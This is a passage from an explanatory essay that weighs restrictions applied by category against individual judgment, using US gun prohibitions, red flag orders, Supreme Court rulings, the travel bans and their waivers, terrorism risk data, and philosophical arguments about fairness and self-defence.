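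Refusing people with felony convictions may not have caused the whole difference. A conviction can change someone's life in other ways, such as supervision by a parole officer or time in prison during the study. But people with convictions would normally be the more dangerous group, so the comparison might understate the effect of refusing them.

California provided a closer comparison in 1991, when it began to bar people with recent convictions for violent misdemeanours from buying guns. Researchers followed 1,654 people aged 21 to 34 with such convictions who tried to buy handguns between 1989 and 1991. Over three years, the buyers' arrest rate for gun or violent crimes was 29% higher than that of the people the state refused, after adjustment for age, sex and criminal history. The two groups' arrest rates for other crimes barely differed. It is hard to explain this pattern by the refused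 people being more law-abiding, because they would then have committed fewer crimes of every kind.

Yet the effect didn't show up in the state's death rates. Alvaro Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues compared California with 32 states that had neither its ban on violent misdemeanants nor the background checks on private sales that it introduced at the same time. They found no change in the rate of firearm deaths over ten years, according to *California Firearm-Related Deaths Not Affected by Background Checks* (2018), an article in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom.

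Both findings can be right. Suppose the people in a newly prohibited category commit 5% of a state's gun crimes, and refusing them guns cuts those crimes by a fifth. Gun crime then falls by 1%, which is much less than it usually changes from year to year. The law would have worked on the people it refused, but nobody could tell from the state's totals.

Restrictions by category also miss many dangerous people. Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026) explain in *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* that a check can prevent a crime only if the dangerous buyer has a history that legally disqualifies them, the record is in the system, somebody runs the check, and the buyer doesn't find another source. In a 2019 survey they cite, 22% of gun owners in states that require checks on all sales got their most recent gun without one. Buyers who pass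 a check on someone else's behalf are another common source of guns used in crime.

Their own study examined five states that had extended background checks to private sales. They compared each state with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of states without such a law whose earlier crime rates had followed a similar path. Any gap that opened after the law took effect was counted as the law's estimated effect. They found almost no effect on armed robberies or assaults with guns.

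However, these estimates were very imprecise. The plausible range for armed robberies ran from 9.7 fewer to 8.4 more per 100,000 people, in states where the average rate was about 30, so the study couldn't rule out a fall of nearly a third. It doesn't support the claim that these laws work, but it doesn't prove that they don't.

Some studies do find effects across whole populations. *The Impact of State Firearm Laws on Homicide and Suicide Deaths* (Siegel, Pahn and colleagues, 2019) analysed all 50 states over 26 years and found lower firearm homicide rates in states that barred people with violent misdemeanour convictions from having guns. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, puts the difference at 18%. States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that statistical adjustment misses, which is one reason such studies disagree with the California evaluation.

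The results for purchase permits are more encouraging. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) studied 48 states and found lower firearm homicide rates where buyers needed a permit, but not where states only extended background checks. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reports that one evaluation linked Connecticut's 1995 permit law to a 40% fall in firearm homicides, although a second method gave a smaller fall. Permits may work better because applicants have to deal with an official in advance, which could deter people who buy on impulse or for someone else. They also require every legitimate buyer to spend time and money, including the great majority who are in no restricted category.

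Charbonneau and colleagues, who include researchers from the RAND Corporation, find some evidence that background checks by licensed dealers reduce firearm homicides. They consider it unclear whether extending the checks to private sales, without a permit system, reduces homicides further.

### Judging one person at a time

Many people who shoot themselves or others belong to none of the prohibited categories. In 2014 a man killed six people in Isla Vista, California, using a knife and handguns that he had bought legally. His family had alerted the authorities weeks earlier, and sheriff's deputies had visited him and left. According to *Assessment of Extreme Risk Protection Order Use in California*, the attack exposed this gap and gave legislators the momentum to create a new kind of court order.

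An extreme risk protection order, or "red flag" order, temporarily bars a person from having guns because of evidence about that person. In California, a police officer, close relative, employer, co-worker or teacher can ask a judge for one. The judge can issue a temporary order of up to 21 days before hearing from the person. To extend it, the judge must hold a hearing and find clear and convincing evidence that the person poses a significant danger to himself or others by having a gun, and that milder measures would not be enough. The extended order lasts one to five years. In many other states, the limit is one year unless a judge renews the order.

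Like other screening done after people gain access, these orders rest on better evidence than a lifelong ban on a category of people, but they can miss someone who lives alone or hides his plans.

The best-known estimate of the benefits of red flag laws comes from Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues, who in 2017 studied 762 cases in which Connecticut police had removed guns under an early law of this type. They estimated that the police prevented one suicide for every 10 to 20 removals. To get this figure, they counted the suicides that did occur among the people whose guns were removed, and used the known fatality rate of each method to estimate how many people had attempted suicide. They then estimated how many more would have died if some of those people had still had their guns.

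To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 people whose guns the police have taken attempt suicide by methods that kill 5% of the time, so 5 die. If 30 of them would otherwise have used a gun, and guns kill 90% of the time, about 30 of the 100 would have died without the removals, so the removals saved about 25 lives. Most of the uncertainty is in how many would have used a gun, which nobody can measure directly. Different assumptions about that number account for much of the gap between estimates of 10 and 20 removals per life saved. The method also assumes that people who keep their guns attempt suicide as often as people who lose them.

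If the estimate is right, the police took guns from 9 to 19 other people for each suicide they prevented. Some of those people may have been dangerous to others, or may have survived a crisis that a gun would have made fatal, so they may not all have been false positives. A year without a gun is a much smaller loss than a lifelong ban. This tradeoff compares well with those of most category restrictions.

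As with purchase bans, a law may benefit individuals without a visible effect on the whole population. *Firearm Violence Following the Implementation of California's Gun Violence Restraining Order Law* (Pear, Wintemute and colleagues, 2022) found no significant reduction in gun assaults or self-harm in San Diego County during the law's first four years. The study left open whether the law had helped the people directly involved.

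In their 2020 book *Weapon of Choice*, law professors Ian Ayres and Fredrick Vars propose letting anyone add his own name to the list of people dealers must refuse to sell guns to, and remove it later after a delay. Someone with recurring depression could sign up while well and be unable to buy a gun if he became suicidal. Washington, Virginia and Utah have passed laws of this kind. Hardly anyone on such a list is there against his will, so the burden on legitimate users is close to zero. The list offers no protection against a man who plans to kill his wife, because he won't sign up.

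### When does a category need proof of danger?

American courts now have to decide whether the government may disarm a whole class of people without showing that each of them is dangerous. The Second Amendment protects the right to keep and bear arms, and since 2022 the government has had to show that a gun law fits the country's historical tradition of regulation. A modern law should resemble older laws in why and how it restricts people, though it doesn't have to match any of them exactly.

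In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on gun possession by people under domestic violence restraining orders. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court did so because judges had historically been able to disarm people who posed a clear threat of violence to others. A judge had found that Zackey Rahimi posed such a threat, and his ban would end when the restraining order did. The decision therefore supported restrictions based on individual findings. But the Court also said that it wasn't ruling out bans on categories of people whom a legislature thinks especially likely to misuse guns.

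The Supreme Court's *United States v. Hemani* (2026) clarified the limits of that reservation. During a search of his family's home, Ali Hemani, a Texan with a steady job, handed over a gun and told federal agents that he used marijuana about every other day. The government charged him under the ban on gun possession by unlawful drug users, which carries up to 15 years in prison and a lifelong loss of gun rights. It didn't claim that he was an addict, that his drug use had ever made him dangerous or that he had done anything with the gun except keep it at home.

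All nine justices agreed that this prosecution violated the Second Amendment. The government had compared the ban with old laws against "habitual drunkards", who could lose their liberty under rules on vagrancy, guardianship and good behaviour. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, found that those laws targeted people whose drinking left them unable to run their own lives, not everyone who drank regularly. The laws seldom had much to do with preventing violence. They also usually required some kind of legal hearing first, while the modern ban applied automatically as soon as a person became an unlawful user.

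The Supreme Court also doubted that drug use was a good proxy for violence. Congress had borrowed its list of drugs from the Controlled Substances Act, which restricts them for many reasons unrelated to violence. On the government's reading, the ban covered a husband who regularly took his wife's sleeping pills and a student who used a friend's Adderall to prepare for exams. The government had also relaxed its treatment of marijuana while most states legalised some use of it, which made it harder to argue that millions of users were unusually dangerous.

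The decision is narrow. It does not settle the bans on addicts and on people who are currently intoxicated, and the government may still try to prove that a particular user or drug is dangerous. The Firearms Policy Coalition (2026), a gun-rights group, welcomed the ruling, saying it places a significantly heavier burden on future prosecutions. Congress could also rewrite the ban to cover only people whose drug use makes them dangerous, according to the Congressional Research Service.

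Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but argued that courts should stop relying on history. She preferred the test they used before 2022, which weighed the government's reasons for a restriction against the burden it imposed. Evidence on how many harmless people a category catches and how much violence it prevents would be central under that test, whereas judges applying the historical test have to ask whether a legislature two centuries ago did something similar.

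### Old and non-violent convictions

*Hemani* didn't decide whether the government may disarm the bookkeeper for life. The majority noted that people with felony convictions, unlike drug users, go through a legal process before they lose their rights. But a forgery trial establishes only that she forged cheques, and no court has considered whether she would be dangerous with a gun.

Federal appeals courts disagree about such cases, as Jackson pointed out. The Third Circuit ruled in 2024 that the ban could not apply to a man whose only relevant conviction was for making a false statement to get food stamps. The Fifth Circuit ruled the same way in 2025 for a man who had failed to pay child support. The Eighth and Ninth Circuits have upheld the ban for people with non-violent felonies without requiring proof that the individual is dangerous.

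Supporters of a class-wide ban say that legislatures, not judges, should decide which crimes show that someone can't be trusted with a gun. A judge who tries to predict violence case by case will sometimes be wrong, and someone may die as a result. The California research gives them some support, since even people with one minor, non-violent conviction had a much higher risk of later violence.

Opponents reply that a higher average risk doesn't justify taking a constitutional right from everyone in the group. Amy Coney Barrett, then an appeals court judge, argued in a 2019 dissent that history allows legislatures to disarm dangerous people but not every felon. The case concerned a man convicted of mail fraud. *Hemani* quotes her warning that a broad power to label groups as dangerous could "quickly swallow" the right. The California studies are also a weak basis for a permanent ban, because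 they followed people for 15 years at most and most of the buyers were young. They provide little evidence about the risk posed by a woman of sixty who committed forgery at thirty. Whether it would be fair to restrict her even if the evidence showed a higher risk is a separate, philosophical question.

A middle position keeps the category broad but lets a person in it regain her gun rights by showing that she isn't dangerous. Federal law has long allowed this, but in 1992 Congress began refusing to let the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives spend money on individual applications, partly because some people who had regained their rights went on to commit gun crimes. Most people with federal convictions could then regain their rights only through a presidential pardon.

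In March 2025 the Justice Department took the task away from the bureau, so the spending ban no longer blocked it. The department soon restored the rights of a small group of people. That July it proposed rules for a general application process, under which registered sex offenders and people with violent felonies would normally be ineligible. Some states have their own procedures. Virginia, for example, lets people ask a court to restore gun rights they lost on mental health grounds.

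Restoring gun rights takes less work than judging everyone individually, because officials investigate only those who apply. They can also consider evidence that didn't exist when the ban began, such as thirty years without an arrest. But the people who were wrongly restricted have to do the work of correcting the mistake. The bookkeeper has to learn that the process exists, gather her records and perhaps pay a lawyer. An official also risks less public blame by refusing her than by approving someone who later commits murder.

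## What has immigration policy shown about excluding by category?

The FBI can find the bookkeeper's forgery conviction because an American court recorded it. A US consular officer who wants to know whether a visa applicant has a criminal record, or once joined an armed group, depends on police and registry offices in another country. If those offices sell false papers or have lost control of half the territory, the officer has little to go on. One response is to refuse everyone who holds that country's passport. Nationality is easy to check, and the officer needs no evidence about the applicant. (In June 2026 a nationality rule reached AI models too.)

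The United States has used entry bans to exclude people by category on a large scale since 2017. These bans provide some evidence of how such a rule works because the government has published its reasons and allowed individual exceptions.

### The American entry bans

In January 2017, President Donald Trump suspended entry by nationals of Iran, Iraq, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen for 90 days. Courts blocked the order. A second order, covering six of those countries, expired before the Supreme Court could rule on it. That September, he issued a proclamation with no end date.

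According to the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), to choose the countries, officials asked whether each government issued secure passports, reported lost ones, and shared information about criminals and suspected terrorists. They also asked whether the country posed other risks, such as sheltering terrorists or refusing to take back citizens whom the US deported. After 50 days of diplomacy, eight countries still did not meet the criteria. Trump restricted seven of them (Chad, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Syria, Venezuela and Yemen), exempted Iraq and added Somalia.

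The restrictions varied in breadth. No Syrian or North Korean could enter, while Iranians could still come as students or exchange visitors. For Venezuela the ban covered only certain officials and their families, because the US had other ways to identify ordinary Venezuelans.

Five of the nine justices upheld the proclamation. Foreigners abroad have no constitutional right to enter, so the majority asked only whether the ban was plausibly related to protecting the country and improving vetting. The challengers said the ban was overbroad and did little for security. The majority replied that judges could not substitute their own predictions for the president's, and said it expressed "no view on the soundness of the policy." The ruling is therefore not evidence that the ban worked.

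Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that hostility to Muslims motivated the ban, which Trump had first presented as a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States". She also compared the decision to *Korematsu*. The majority rejected the comparison but declared that *Korematsu* had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

President Joe Biden ended the ban in 2021. Trump imposed a larger one covering 19 countries in June 2025 and expanded it that December. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded "Travel Ban" to Take Effect January 1, 2026* (2025) counts 39 countries in the expanded version, plus people traveling on Palestinian Authority documents.

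| Who may not enter | Countries from 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Immigrants and temporary visitors | Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, Burma, Chad, Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Haiti, Iran, Laos, Libya, Mali, Niger, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Yemen |
| Immigrants, tourists, business visitors, students and exchange visitors | Angola, Antigua and Barbuda, Benin, Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire, Cuba, Dominica, Gabon, The Gambia, Malawi, Mauritania, Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Togo, Tonga, Venezuela, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
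| Immigrants only | Turkmenistan |

The White House's December proclamation, *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals*, leaves existing visas valid. It exempts US permanent residents, diplomats, persecuted minorities from Iran, dual nationals who travel on the passport of an unlisted country, and athletes coming for major events such as the World Cup, along with their coaches and close relatives. But it ends a broad exemption for immigrants joining family members in the US.

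NAFSA, an association for international education, reports that the US immigration service also used the list to pause final decisions on pending requests for immigration benefits.

### Danger or missing information?

The government chose these countries mainly because it can't check their citizens. According to the White House, hospitals in one country have no reliable way to report births, and officials in another write birth and marriage certificates by hand on ordinary paper. A third country's government refuses to give sample passports to the US, so American officers can't easily spot forgeries.

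If that is the reason, nationality is a proxy for missing information, which is a proxy for danger, and either proxy can be wrong.

The travel ban excludes people by nationality, but the records needed to vet them may be in another country. If a Yemeni nurse has lived in Germany since she was three, anything she has done as an adult would be in German records, which American officers can obtain and trust. The ban still covers her unless she has become a German citizen and can travel on a German passport. It doesn't cover a German-born man who spent his twenties in Syria, although nobody can check what he did there.

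Missing records also don't make a person dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one applicant in 100,000 is a terrorist and that good records would expose 80% of terrorists. About one in 500,000 people admitted with good records would then be a terrorist, compared with one in 100,000 admitted without records. The second risk is five times as high but still very low. The government's best reply is that terrorists may seek out countries with weak records because their pasts are harder to check there, which would make terrorists more common among applicants from those countries. That could be true, but it would take evidence beyond the missing records to show that these applicants are more dangerous.

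Officials have considered more than missing information when choosing which countries to restrict. In 2017 Somalia met the standard for sharing information and Iraq did not, yet Trump banned many Somalis and spared Iraqis. The government explained that Somalia had trouble identifying its citizens, controlled little of its territory and had many terrorists, while Iraq was a close partner against the Islamic State. These distinctions may be sensible, but partnership with the United States doesn't improve a government's records.

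The 2025 extension moved further from the original reason. For ten of the fifteen countries that Trump added to the partial list, the only specific ground he published was that many visitors overstayed their visas. For Antigua and Barbuda and for Dominica, it was that they had sold citizenship to people who didn't live there, which could let someone from a banned country buy a new passport. (The White House says that further reasons are classified.)

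Overstaying is much more common than terrorism, so a ban aimed at it has fewer false positives for each person it correctly stops. In the 2024 fiscal year, 28% of tourists and business visitors from Laos overstayed, or about one for every 2.5 who left on time. The rate for Senegal was 4.3%, or about one for every 22. But an overstay usually does far less harm than an attack, so preventing one justifies a much smaller burden. The ban also blocks permanent immigrants from these countries, who can't overstay.

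Refusing them makes more sense as pressure on their governments, another purpose the proclamation states. In 2017, diplomacy led many governments to hand over sample passports and agree to share information about suspected terrorists. They did so before the September ban took effect, so it is hard to know how much the ban added. The US lifted its restrictions on Chad in 2018 because Chad's practices had improved, then imposed a full ban on Chadians in 2025. Turkmenistan regained its visitor visas within about six months of the June 2025 ban by improving its procedures.

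Pressure can only work on a government that is able to respond. The proclamation says that Syria lacks an adequate central authority to issue passports, and that another listed government fully controls only 40% of its country. Citizens of such countries cannot make themselves eligible, and their governments cannot currently do it for them.

### Waivers on paper and in practice

A rule-maker can keep a broad category and still let harmless people through by allowing individual exceptions. The 2017 proclamation let consular officers waive the ban for an applicant who showed that refusal would cause undue hardship and that her entry would serve the national interest without threatening public safety. It suggested waivers for people who needed urgent medical care or wanted to live with close relatives.

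Even a generous officer would have had to refuse many harmless people under these conditions. A retired teacher who wanted to see the Grand Canyon posed no danger, but staying at home would cause her no great hardship. The safety condition could also be hard for her to meet, because her only evidence might be her country's records, and the government had banned her because it didn't trust them.

In his dissent in *Trump v. Hawaii*, Justice Stephen Breyer cited State Department figures showing that officers approved 2 waivers for 6,555 eligible applicants in the first month. The government later said the total had risen to 430 after four months, which would be about 1.6% of eligible applicants if each month had as many as the first. The figures don't show how many applicants met all three conditions for a waiver, so we can't tell from them how many refusals were mistakes.

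Breyer had other evidence that the problem went beyond a slow start. He could find no guidance telling officers how to decide. In a separate case, a consular official swore that officers were not allowed to use their discretion and that the waiver process was "window dressing". The embassy in Djibouti, which handled applications from Yemen, reportedly had instructions to grant waivers only in rare cases of imminent danger.

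A Yemeni girl with cerebral palsy could no longer move or speak because the war had cut off her medicine, and her doctors said she would not survive in Yemen. The US embassy refused her visa and ticked a box saying it would not grant a waiver. After a brief to the Supreme Court described her case, the officer wrote that she had always thought the girl qualified but had needed a supervisor's approval. The girl eventually entered the US. Most applicants don't have lawyers who can bring their case to the Supreme Court's attention.

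Breyer also found that few people were getting visas that the ban still allowed. In the first three months of 2018, the US issued 258 student visas to people from Iran, Libya, Yemen and Somalia, less than a quarter of the number needed to match the pace of 2016. Students mostly apply in the summer, which weakens this comparison. Some may also have stopped applying because they thought the ban covered them.

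The majority called Breyer's statistics selective, and he agreed that no court had tested them. He wanted to send the case back so that a court could do so. His evidence supports the conclusion that waivers reduced the burden very little in the first few months. It is less clear whether this was deliberate or resulted from vague criteria and cautious officials. Consular officers, like the officials who decide whether to restore gun rights, risk less blame by refusing a request than by granting it.

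The 2025 bans make less allowance for people with strong personal reasons to travel. Under the December proclamation, the attorney general and the secretaries of state and homeland security, or officials they choose, can make exceptions that serve US national interests, but hardship to the applicant is no longer a stated ground. The fixed exemptions don't track danger very closely either. Some athletes are exempt, for example, although their birth certificates are no more reliable than those of their neighbours.

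### Screening before entry or after it

Waivers are meant to improve a decision made at the border. A government could instead admit more people and decide later whom to remove. In *The Second-Order Structure of Immigration Law* (2007), Adam Cox and Eric Posner compared the two approaches. They noted that most writing on immigration is about how many people and what kind of people a country should admit, and much less is about how to identify them. In a published comment, *Choosing Immigrants, Making Citizens*, Hiroshi Motomura described the task as screening in only the applicants who meet the country's criteria.

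Cox and Posner concluded that screening immigrants after entry is more accurate than screening before entry, because the government can consider their conduct, such as whether they find work or commit crimes, as well as their nationality, education and family ties.

Screening immigrants before entry can also be harsher on harmless people than admitting everyone on probation. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply to immigrate, and 100 of them would commit a serious crime within five years. A government that screens before entry refuses 60 of the 100, along with 20% of the harmless applicants, or 1,980 people. A second government admits everyone on five years' probation and eventually removes 90 of the 100, along with 1% of the harmless immigrants, or 99 people.

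Probation makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. But many of the 90 will have committed a crime before the government removes them, so people are harmed while it waits for better evidence. Each of the 99 harmless people who are removed also loses more than if she had been refused at the border. A refused applicant still has her old home and job, while someone removed after four years may have sold her house and may have to take her children out of the only school they remember. In this example, harmless people lose more in total under probation if removal is more than 20 times as bad as refusal.

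Probation also affects immigrants whom the government never removes. Cox and Posner warned that risk-averse immigrants may avoid investments that are useful only in the host country. Suppose an immigrant nurse could spend $20,000 on a local licence that would earn her an extra $21,000 if she stayed. If she has a 10% chance of removal before it pays off, her expected extra earnings fall to $18,900, which is less than the licence costs. An even smaller chance would deter a cautious person. The host country would have one fewer nurse, even though she was harmless and the government never made a mistake about her.

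Cox and Posner thought that during the twentieth century the US came to rely more on screening immigrants after entry. They counted illegal immigration as a form of this screening, because it lets the government see how people live and work in the country before deciding whether to remove them. A formal guest-worker programme could use similar information while giving its workers permission to be there.

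A government can use probation only if it can remove people. The December 2025 proclamation says that permanent residents have stronger legal rights than visitors and are harder to remove even when a danger appears, and it gives this as a reason to be stricter about admitting immigrants. Rights that protect people after entry can therefore make it harder for others to get in.

But even strict border officers can't identify someone who becomes dangerous only later. The brothers Dritan, Shain and Eljvir Duka crossed illegally from Mexico with their parents in 1984, when all three were five or younger. In 2007 the police arrested them for planning an attack on Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey.

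### How large is the risk?

In a risk analysis for the Cato Institute (2025), Alex Nowrasteh tried to measure the danger that entry bans are meant to reduce. He identified 237 foreign-born people who planned, attempted or carried out attacks on US soil from 1975 to 2024. He recorded the visa on which each first entered and divided responsibility for each attack's victims equally among its foreign-born perpetrators. He then compared the deaths with the US population in each year.

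Most of the 237 attackers and plotters killed nobody, but as a group they killed 3,046 people. A resident's annual chance of dying in such an attack was about one in 4.6 million. The chance of dying in an ordinary murder was about 330 times higher.

| How the attackers first entered | Resident's annual chance of being killed |
|---|---|
| Tourist visas (excluding the Visa Waiver Program) | 1 in 4.9 million |
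| As refugees | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| Visa Waiver Program, for visitors from certain countries who need no visa | 1 in 13.9 billion |
| Illegally | No deaths |

These odds measure the danger to Americans, not the danger posed by a typical visa holder. Far more people enter as tourists than as refugees, so the table can't show which group has the higher share of terrorists. Earlier editions included the number of visas issued, but this one doesn't.

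The September 11 attacks account for 97.8% of the deaths and nearly all of those in the tourist row. Without them, the risk is much lower. Foreign-born terrorists killed 44 people from the day after those attacks to the end of 2024, which puts the annual chance of being killed in such an attack at about one in 165 million. A 2026 update from the Cato Institute reports five attacks and eight deaths during Trump's second term and puts the current chance at about one in 85 million. It also reports that native-born terrorists have killed 6.3 people for every one killed by a foreign-born terrorist since September 11.

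The bans also appear to be underinclusive. Of the 237, 19 came from Saudi Arabia, more than from any other country, and Saudis killed about 2,355 people. Pakistan tied for second with 16. Neither country was on the 2017 list or the 2025 lists. Business Insider, reporting on an earlier edition, noted that no terrorist from the seven countries in the first 2017 order had killed anyone in the US. That changed in September 2017, when a Sudanese-born man murdered one person in Tennessee.

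The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports much freer immigration and filed a brief against the 2017 ban. But several of Nowrasteh's choices make foreigners look more dangerous. When Americans and foreigners attacked together, he attributed all the deaths to the foreigners. He also counted people whom the FBI had entrapped.

A more serious objection is that the past risk may be low because of the screening in place at the time. If officers turned away terrorists, those people are missing from the data, and it would be a mistake to cite the low death toll as a reason to stop screening. Nowrasteh accepts that past trends may not continue and credits the existing checks with a low error rate.

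This is a strong argument for screening, but a weaker one for banning whole nationalities. For most of those fifty years, the US checked applicants from these countries individually and admitted many of them. The low death toll is therefore some evidence that individual checks were enough. That evidence is weaker for a country whose records have since collapsed, as Syria's may have during its civil war.

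The data are also a poor guide to rare, very large attacks. One attack on the scale of September 11 in fifty years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one every nine years to one every 2,000 years. At the higher rate, such attacks would kill about 330 people a year on average, and a resident's annual chance of dying in one would be roughly one in a million. An attack with a nuclear or biological weapon could be far worse, and fifty years without one is little evidence about a danger that might appear once in several centuries. The Cato Institute's *A Minuscule Possibility* replies to such doubts that a base rate is only a starting point, which analysts should adjust when they have new evidence. On this view, supporters of a ban have to show what has changed.

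### What risk justifies refusing all refugees from one place?

Even with an estimate of the risk, a country has to decide how much of it to accept. Law & Liberty's *What Gun Control and Refugee Admissions Policies Have in Common* draws on Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher of natural rights, to address this question. Grotius thought that people who flee their country out of necessity have a right to settle elsewhere, because the earth originally belonged to everyone in common. That right depended on refugees obeying the laws of their new home and not stirring up "tumult and sedition".

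A government may refuse someone whom it has specific reasons to suspect. A harder question is how high the risk must be before it may refuse a large group of refugees, such as those from Syria, when a few of them may be terrorists and nobody knows which. According to the essay, an overinclusive refusal would raise no question of natural justice if admitting refugees were only charity. But if refugees have a right to refuge, a government can't refuse everyone from a country just because the danger is greater than zero.

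Someone who rejects Grotius can simply deny that there is such a right. The essay concedes that the law doesn't oblige nations to admit refugees, but thinks a nation that believes in natural rights, as the Declaration of Independence does, can't stop there. It allows a government to value its own citizens' lives more highly than those of foreigners. It asks only that the government weigh the risk in a recognisably similar way to the risks it accepts at home, such as those from gun ownership. (Whether gun bans and entry bans must stand or fall together is a separate question of fairness.)

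The essay doesn't name a threshold, but there is one in Nowrasteh's analysis that can be used for comparison. He cites a review of 132 federal decisions about substances that cause cancer, which found that regulators did not act when a person's risk of death was below one in 700,000. The risk from all foreign-born terrorists over the fifty years was less than a sixth of that threshold, and the risk from refugees was about one five-thousandth of it. However, people may reasonably fear a deliberate attack more than a chemical, and a count of deaths leaves out the wars and new security laws that a large attack can lead to.

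Another approach is to calculate how small each refugee's loss would have to be for a ban to be worthwhile. Nowrasteh's odds imply that refugees killed about four Americans in fifty years. He values a life at $15 million, so those deaths amount to a loss of $1.2 million a year. More than 15,000 Syrian refugees arrived in the US in 2016. Even if refusing that many Syrians each year had prevented every killing by a refugee from any country, it would have been worthwhile only if each of them lost less than $80 by being turned away. Valuing each American life ten times as highly raises the figure to $800, which is still very little compared with what someone loses by having to stay in a war zone.

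This calculation leaves out injuries and the possibility of a much deadlier attack. A supporter of the ban would have to rely on that possibility and explain why the attackers would come as refugees. The September 11 hijackers entered on ordinary visas, mostly as tourists, so refusing refugees would not have stopped them.

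## Is it fair to restrict people who have done nothing wrong?

A restriction can prevent more harm than it causes and still seem unfair to the people it covers. A harmless refugee might accept all the risk estimates but ask why she should have to stay in a war zone because of what a stranger might do. She objects to who bears the harm, so showing that the total benefit is larger doesn't answer her objection.

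Lester Hunt, a philosopher, made this complaint about guns in FEE's *Why Gun Control Is Unjust* (2017), an essay for a libertarian foundation. His argument runs:

- Restricting everyone's access to guns penalises innocent people for what others do.
- It is unjust to penalise innocent people for what others do.
- Restricting everyone's access to guns is therefore unjust.

Hunt uses "everyone" to mean competent, law-abiding adults. He accepts laws that keep guns from children and from people with a relevant history of crime or mental illness. He also sees some sense in restricting things that do harm even when used carefully, such as his car, which adds a little pollution on every trip. But the revolver he inherited from his father has never hurt anyone. It may even make him safer because it is dangerous, just as armed bodyguards make a president safer.

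### A penalty or a shared cost?

The argument depends on what "penalise" means. In the strict sense, a penalty is a loss that the state imposes on someone as blame for wrongdoing. A city that bans handguns doesn't blame each owner for the city's murders. If a court fines an owner for keeping her gun, it punishes her for breaking the ban, not for a murder someone else committed. The ban itself isn't a penalty in this sense, so Hunt's first premise is false.

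In a looser sense, the state penalises people whenever it makes them worse off because of what others do. A handgun ban does this, but so do the taxes that pay for prisons, and the queues at airport security, which exist because a few people have attacked aircraft. Few people think these taxes and queues are unjust, so penalising the innocent in this sense isn't always unjust. Hunt needs to explain why a handgun ban is different.

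LaFollette (2000), another philosopher, compared gun ownership with drunk driving. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, but hardly anybody objects to a law against it. One drunken drive might cause harm, but allowing drunk driving certainly will, even though nobody can predict who will be hurt. If the same is true of guns, the fact that one revolver has never hurt anyone doesn't settle whether the state should let people own them. LaFollette also cited an estimate that thieves steal at least half a million guns a year in the US. A careful owner can therefore add slightly to the danger without doing anything wrong, which makes her gun more like Hunt's car than Hunt allowed.

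The comparison with drunk driving isn't perfect. A drunk driver has made himself more dangerous, and he can obey the law by taking a taxi, but a handgun ban leaves a careful owner no lawful way to keep her gun.

LaFollette's discussion of felons is a bigger problem for Hunt. Felons who have served their sentences owe society nothing more for their crimes, and most would probably harm nobody if they owned guns. The state still disarms them because, as a group, they are more likely to do harm. LaFollette challenged the alternative justification, that felons forfeit the right by their crimes, by pointing out that drunk drivers don't lose their licences forever and that the ban also covers felons who never used a gun. Released felons also regain their full protection against unlawful searches.

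Hunt allows the state to disarm people with a history of mental illness as well as violent felons, so he can't justify both restrictions by pointing to past wrongdoing. People with a history of mental illness may have done nothing wrong, and many would never hurt anyone. If it is fair to restrict them because of a statistical risk, then restricting other people isn't unfair merely because they are innocent.

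### Does a right of self-defence change the answer?

Losing a gun may differ from waiting in a queue because some people need guns to stay alive. Huemer (2016) used this point in *Gun Rights and Noncompliance* to argue against a complete ban on private guns. He described Ruth Bunnell, who called the San Jose police in 1972 to report that her estranged husband was coming to kill her. They told her to call back when he got there. He arrived 45 minutes later and stabbed her to death before she could call. Her estate sued the city, but the courts dismissed the case because the police owed a duty to society in general, not to her in particular.

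Huemer argued that a state that refuses to guarantee a person's safety can't justly stop her from protecting herself. In his example, a killer breaks into a house, and as the victim reaches for his gun, an accomplice grabs it and runs away. The killer then stabs the victim. The accomplice is less guilty than the killer, but he has still seriously wronged the victim. In Huemer's view, a state that bans guns wrongs people in the same way, because it knows that some of those it disarms will die as a result.

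Huemer accepted that the state may sometimes violate someone's rights, but only if doing so prevents harm "many times greater" than the harm it does to that person. He gave the example of a jury that knows a defendant is innocent but expects riots to kill several people if it acquits him. Almost everyone thinks the jury must acquit. Huemer doubted that a gun ban would prevent that much harm, partly because the people most willing to obey it are the least dangerous.

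LaFollette denied that owning a gun is a fundamental right, a term he reserved for rights that protect something everyone needs for a good life, such as free speech. A gun is only a means to safety, and not every means to something essential is a fundamental right. But he thought people have a weaker right to own guns, derived from a general right to live as they wish without harming others. The state needs good evidence of harm to override this weaker right, but not the overwhelming case that a fundamental right would require.

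In *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, McMahan argues that self-defence matters because people have a more basic right to physical security. Prisoners live among unusually violent people, and guards can't always reach them in time, yet the state denies them guns. McMahan says this doesn't violate their rights if each prisoner is safer unarmed and protected by guards than he would be if all the prisoners could have guns. He also thinks the accomplice is a poor comparison, because a state that bans guns tries to disarm the killer as well as the victim, and it provides police.

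Readers of the post objected that prisons are a poor model for a society in which most gun owners are not criminals. Huemer raised a different objection to an earlier version of the argument, which McMahan published in 2012. He argued that if the ban only reduces the total number of attacks, the state is acting like a jury that convicts an innocent man to prevent riots. He also denied that the ban makes every individual safer, because a woman whose violent husband outweighs her by fifty pounds needs a gun even if he doesn't have one.

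A gun ban might reduce a woman's chance of being murdered, along with everyone else's, when nobody has threatened her, but increase it once her husband has threatened to kill her. Issuing gun permits to people under a specific threat would answer much of Huemer's objection without giving up the ban, provided that officials could do so within hours.

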